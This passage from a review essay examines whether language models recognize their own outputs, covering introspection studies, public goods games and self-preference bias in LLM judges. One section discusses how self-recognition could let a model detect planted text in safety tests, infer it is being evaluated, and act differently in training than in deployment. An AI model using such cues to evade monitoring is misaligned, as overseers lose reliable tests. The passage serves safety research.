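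Studies of other kinds of self-knowledge have also produced conflicting results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) compared 21 models' statements about grammar with the probabilities they assign to sentences, and found that the statements revealed nothing specific to the model making them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behavior better than another model's explanation does.

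Training a model to describe itself can also change the behavior it is describing. Blandfort and Pawar warn that the trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training. In their results, Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74), but Qwen2.5-72B's correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85). *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations follow its current behavior if at least 70% of its training labels agree with that behavior.

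Betley and colleagues' result conflicts less with *Strangers to Themselves* than it seems to, because they tested whether models know about a large overall tendency, while the correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* ignore overall levels. Suppose a model gambles in 88%, 90% and 92% of cases in three kinds of situation and predicts 90% for all three. Its predictions are very accurate, but its correlation would count as zero because it didn't predict where it gambles most. A general theory of AI assistants can't explain why a model's description of itself changes after training. The change could be explained by training that shifts the model's choices and descriptions in the same direction, and neither study's baseline rules that out.

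### Telling a model that it is playing itself

A model might also reveal self-recognition by treating a copy of itself differently from other agents. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a public goods game, in which each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players who contribute *C* and *C*′, the first player ends the round with

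10 − *C* + 0.8 × (*C* + *C*′)

A player therefore loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes if the other player's choice is fixed, but gains 0.6 if the other player always matches its choice. A selfish player that expects a copy to do whatever it does should contribute everything.

In some games the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others they told it that it was playing itself, by name. In the first two studies the claim that a model was playing itself was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The researchers also told each player to favor the common good, told it to favor itself, or gave it neither instruction. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when the prompt gave its own name.

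| Model | Common good, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | Selfish, study 1 | Selfish, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The second study reworded the instructions and dropped both the reminders of whom the models were playing and the request for their reasoning. Most effects shrank, and some changed direction. In a third study, each model played three real copies of itself. Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points *more* when it was instructed to favor the common good and the prompt gave its name, while GPT-4o showed no significant effect.

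The name clearly influenced the models, but recognition would mean working out from evidence that the other player is a copy, and here the conclusion was in the prompt. In the first study, most of the models already differed by two or three points in round one, before they had seen any moves. They also accepted, or at least acted on, the claim when it was false. In the third study, the opponents were copies whether or not the prompt gave the name, so any difference came from the wording.

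It isn't clear that the models took the named opponent to be themselves. The prompt was "You will play a game with GPT-4o", which means "with yourself" only to a model that knows it is GPT-4o. Sonnet 4 once reasoned that the name "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested its opponent was another AI, not a human. Long and Teplica didn't try naming a different model, which would have shown whether a model's own name has more effect than another model's.

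To test recognition, researchers would have to keep the wording the same and vary whether the opponent is really a copy. A difference in contributions would still be ambiguous, because a copy might play more generously than another model, and the model could respond to that generosity without recognizing the copy. Researchers could help resolve this by asking the model afterwards which opponent was the copy.

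## What does self-recognition leave unproved?

Even if a model correctly identified which of its opponents was a copy of itself, it might not be conscious or know that it is an AI. The table lists six claims that people base on positive results, roughly in order of how much they assert, and the evidence each would need.

| Claim about the system | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It tells its own output from others' | It beats chance against foils of similar style and quality |
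| It attributes the output to itself | What it learns from the output changes its answers about itself more than its answers about other systems |
| It uses the attribution to guide action | Its behavior changes in a task that never mentions authorship |
| It has a lasting self-concept | One representation serves many tasks and takes in new facts about the system |
| It knows its nature and situation | It can work out that it is an AI, and whether it is in training or in use |
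| It is conscious | Researchers have no agreed test |

A system doesn't have to satisfy these in order. A chatbot whose instructions say "you are an AI model" has some knowledge of its nature even if it can't recognize its own writing, and an octopus may feel pain without recognizing itself.

### From telling apart to attributing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, make only the smallest of these claims. They use "self" to mean that the same model wrote and is reading the text, and do not suggest that the model has any notion of itself. They showed GPT-4 one news summary at a time and asked whether it was the author. It gave an average probability of 3.9% for its own summaries and 1.3% for those by people, so its answers contained some information about authorship, but it denied writing nearly every summary. It gave a higher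 probability to summaries by Llama 2, a weaker model, than to its own (19.5%, compared with 3.9%).

The best reason to take a model's confident answer of "mine" at face value is that it can depend on a general representation of "me", as it apparently does in Llama. But a little training can attach the word to another model's style, which is the best reason for doubt. A researcher could test whether the answer affects the model's confidence in its own abilities. If a model labels an essay full of arithmetic mistakes as its own, its confidence in its own arithmetic should fall, and by more than if it had attributed the essay to another model.

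There is better evidence that models act on information about who wrote a message. Li and colleagues edited models' activations during the secret-number game, which never asks about authorship. They did this in nine combinations of model and instructions where the model already treated its own messages differently from the user's. In all nine, at least one edit shifted the model's role as predicted, and no edit shifted it the other way. But the edits concerned the role tag, which may not match the true author.

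Li and colleagues call this capacity a functional self, the ability to distinguish information that belongs to one's own role from information from elsewhere. They set aside subjective experience because it has no accepted external test. Their approach has the major strength of being falsifiable, since they predicted what their edits would do and then checked. But an email program that files sent and received messages separately also has a functional self by this definition. Researchers can also test other senses of self, such as whether a model takes in new facts about itself or knows that it is an AI.

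### Public and private self-awareness

Animal researchers draw a related distinction between public and private self-awareness. Public self-awareness is attention to what others can observe about oneself, such as appearance and behavior. Private self-awareness is attention to one's own mental states, such as goals, memories and intentions.

Researchers disagree about whether a mirror test can reveal private self-awareness (awareness of one's own mental states) or only public self-awareness (awareness of one's body and behavior). Some argue that an animal that recognizes itself by matching its movements to the image is attending only to its behavior, so it has shown public self-awareness at most. Others reply that an animal familiar with its reflection no longer needs to check the match, so it must be comparing the reflection with a remembered image of itself, which is a mental state.

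Kobayashi and colleagues take the second view and extend it to the cleaner wrasse. Their fish visited the mirror most often when shown a picture of a larger rival. The researchers argue that if the fish had only wanted to measure themselves, they would have gone most often when the rival was the same size, since that comparison is the hardest. They conclude that the fish were deciding whether to attack, and that they have intentions, goals and a mental image of their bodies. They call the species the first nonhuman animal shown to have private self-awareness.

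This argument is weak because having a mental state is different from attending to it. A guided missile compares its course with its target, but nobody thinks it is aware of having a goal. The fish's memory of its size may be in its head, but any rival can see the size itself. To have private self-awareness, the fish would have to register something about the memory, for instance that it was out of date.

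A language model's text is public in the same sense, so a model that recognizes its own text shows public self-awareness at most. Lindsey's experiment, in which Claude seemed to check a forced reply against its own earlier activations, comes closer to showing private self-awareness. But the check works only within a conversation. A lasting self-concept would have to be stored in the model's parameters or in notes that a product saves between conversations.

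### Knowing what it is

St. Amand and colleagues define situational awareness as a model's knowledge of itself and of the context it is running in. Safety researchers worry that a model with enough of this knowledge could behave well in training and pursue other aims once deployed.

Recognizing its own text could help a model work out that it is being tested. Some safety measures insert a weaker model's text into the record of a stronger model's work, either to make the work safer or to see how the stronger model reacts. A model that realized it hadn't written the text might infer that somebody was testing it. Current models have read a great deal about how developers test AI, so they have most of the information they need to make this inference. But a model can still reach the wrong conclusion from what it knows. GPT-5 concluded that GPT-5 didn't exist, even though it knew enough about OpenAI's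 products to reason about them.

A system can learn to pick out its own outputs without knowing that they are its own, which matters if its developers want to keep it ignorant of itself. Suppose they build a system to forecast events, and its forecasts appear in the news reports it reads. It may learn to pick them out but treat their author as one more forecaster with a recognizable style, like a burglar who studies her own crimes without knowing that they are hers. If the system passed a self-recognition test, the developers would have reason to look more closely, because it would only need to learn that it was that author to identify itself. Passing wouldn't show that it already knew this.

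Failing a self-recognition test is weak evidence that a model lacks information about itself. Six of the models that Li and colleagues tested had a self-index but didn't use it when asked who wrote a message. A model might also decline to claim its own text out of caution, or because post-training discouraged such claims.

The developers could look for unused information with a classifier trained on the system's activations, or by training a copy of the system to answer the question. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 500 labeled examples, and its recognition of its own summaries rose from chance to nearly perfect. But the labels may have taught it what its summaries look like. The developers could check this by training an unrelated model on the same labels. If it learned just as well, the labels probably supplied the information.

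A safety measure that depends on planted text might fail even if the system cannot recognize itself. St. Amand and colleagues point out that the planted text usually comes from a weaker model, so the system may be able to detect it from the difference in quality alone.

### The gaming problem

The most ambitious inference is from self-recognition to consciousness. The best case for it relies on higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner represents itself as being in that state. On these theories, a system that represented its own states would have something that matters for consciousness. But a model can recognize text it wrote by representing the text, without representing any of its own states.

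In an essay for the magazine Aeon, also carried by York University's news site YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch give a reason to distrust this kind of behavioral evidence. They start with how researchers study sentience, the capacity to feel, in animals. No single test settles whether an animal feels pain, so researchers look for many markers, such as nursing a wound, giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus, or coming to prefer a place where the animal once received a painkiller. Evidence like this helped persuade the United Kingdom to recognize octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in law. None of these markers involves self-recognition, so failing a mirror test is weak evidence about whether an animal can feel.

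Andrews and Birch argue that the same markers are unreliable in AI because of what they call the gaming problem. A language model learns from human writing which descriptions of feelings people find believable. In 2022 Google's LaMDA told an engineer, Blake Lemoine, that being turned off would be "exactly like death", and he came to believe that it was sentient. Those words are evidence of fear when a person says them, but a system without feelings could produce them after training on enough human text, without intending to deceive anyone.

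Physical markers have the same problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors, and it makes a pained face when someone presses on it. To do this, it only has to register the pressure and produce the matching expression. But octopuses have not learned from human data which behavior will convince us that they are sentient, so if an octopus displays many varied markers, sentience is the best explanation.

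Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker loses its evidential value once a system can game it. This is right if a system without feelings would display the marker as often as one with them, but developers could make a system without feelings less likely to display it. For example, they could remove every discussion of feelings from the training text and see whether the model still described having any. This would be hard to do thoroughly, since feelings come up in almost everything people write. Andrews and Birch prefer to look for features of a system's internal design that it can't imitate. They hope to identify these by comparing animals in which sentience evolved independently, and think current theories of consciousness aren't ready for the task. As an exception, they would take the possibility of pain seriously if a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain displayed the same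 pain markers as the animal.

The gaming problem undermines a model's statement that it recognizes itself, because human writing is full of such statements. A high score on own-text recognition avoids this problem, because nothing people have written reveals which of two new summaries the model produced. A model that scores well therefore has a real ability, but a simple classifier can have the same ability, and few people would call a classifier conscious.

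Researchers can also ask whether a model *believes* that it is conscious. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) questioned several open-weight models about their consciousness and checked the answers with classifiers trained on the models' activations. They state the result in their title, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*. A positive result would have shown only that the models believed they were conscious, and they could have picked up that belief from human text.

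### Favoring one's own output

A model can treat its own output differently, with practical consequences, even if it has no self-concept. The best-studied example is self-preference. Developers often use language models as judges to grade models' answers, because people are slower and more expensive. A judge that favors its own output distorts the rankings and can distort training that relies on its grades.

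Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They showed a model two summaries of a news article and asked in separate prompts which one it had written and which it preferred. They then trained GPT-3.5 to recognize its own summaries and measured its preferences again. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable. The table gives the results for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A score of 0.5 means no tendency either way.

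| Training | Picks own summary as its own | Prefers own summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognize own summaries | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Self-preference rose and fell with self-recognition, even in the control groups. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference, but they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it.

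The controls also suggest a less interesting explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary may have kept doing so whatever the question was, because the questions had almost the same wording and the answer always had to be "1" or "2". Its two scores would then match because it was answering the same question both times. The same could be true of the model trained on recognition. Results for Llama 2 were also erratic. Training it on 500 examples from XSUM, another set of articles, lowered its recognition score on that set from 0.51 to 0.45.

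St. Amand and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a judging task that looked different from the training. They trained three models on recognition, then had each rank its own answers among other models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Training on pairs of chatbot responses moved GPT-OSS 20B's own answers up by an average of 0.76 places in its rankings, and Qwen 3.0 30B's by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training.

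They also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim GPT-OSS 120B's text, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. So a judge can come to favor text it has learned to call its own, even when another model wrote it. But it might favor any style it has been trained to pick. Researchers could test this by training a judge to identify Qwen's text *as Qwen's*. If its preference for Qwen's answers rose just as much, learning to claim the text as its own would not explain the increase.

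*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of that idea. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognize. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. The researchers paired each model's own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally, and showed it each one under both a true and a false label.

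| | Labeled "your own selection" | Labeled as another language model's |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's own selection** | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| **Another model's selection** | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its rating by about 0.4 points, and all ten judges showed this effect. The real source made almost no difference. The effect was smaller and less uniform in a second experiment with research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

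Telling a model that something is its own work is therefore enough to change its judgment. The model doesn't have to recognize anything. It doesn't need a self-concept either, because it could have learned from human writing that people speak well of their own work.

### Bias or good judgment?

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, because the answer may be better. In a study by Panickssery and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4's summaries to those of the other two models in 57% and 63% of cases. GPT-4's average preference for its own summaries was higher, at 0.71 on one set of articles and 0.91 on the other, but those averages include comparisons with human-written summaries, where its self-preference was strongest.

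*Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for answer quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this isn't enough. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly is also likely to be bad at grading answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

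They therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and calculated

P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

The test compares how often a model picks its own worse answer over a better one with how often it picks another model's worse answer over that same better one. On AlpacaEval, for example, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own worse answer about 38% of the time and other models' worse answers about 33% of the time, so only about five percentage points are due to the answer being its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline rate for other models' answers accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

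The result that Panickssery and colleagues reported for untrained models did not hold in the new analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to pick their own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries, though some of these comparisons involved only 59 to 173 articles. A real bias remained on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where seven of 11 models significantly favored their own wrong answers, including Llama 3.3 70B by 23 points.

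Subtracting the baseline could also hide some bias. If a judge favors any answer that resembles its own, including answers by other models, the subtraction will remove that preference and leave only the part specific to its own answers.

Recognition may contribute to the remaining self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found more self-preference when a judge identified the output as its own, especially on programming problems. The quality heuristic could produce the same pattern, because a judge that overrates an answer is also more likely to identify it as its own.

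*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a bias that seems not to depend on recognition. When models judged answers to medical questions, every model ranked its own answers more favorably than outside judges did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The models still favored their own answers when they could see which model had written each one. The researchers conclude that hiding the names does very little to reduce the bias, which they describe as an affinity for the model's own output. Names may matter less than the labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment because a model that doesn't know its own name can't use it to identify its answers.

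An affinity like this could arise simply because the judge and the author have the same beliefs. If a teacher took her own exam and graded every paper against an answer key she wrote from memory, she would give herself high marks even with the names removed, because the key would contain the same mistakes. Using a related model as the judge may not solve the problem, since it may make those mistakes too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies in which judges favored answers from their own model family, or from models that functioned similarly.
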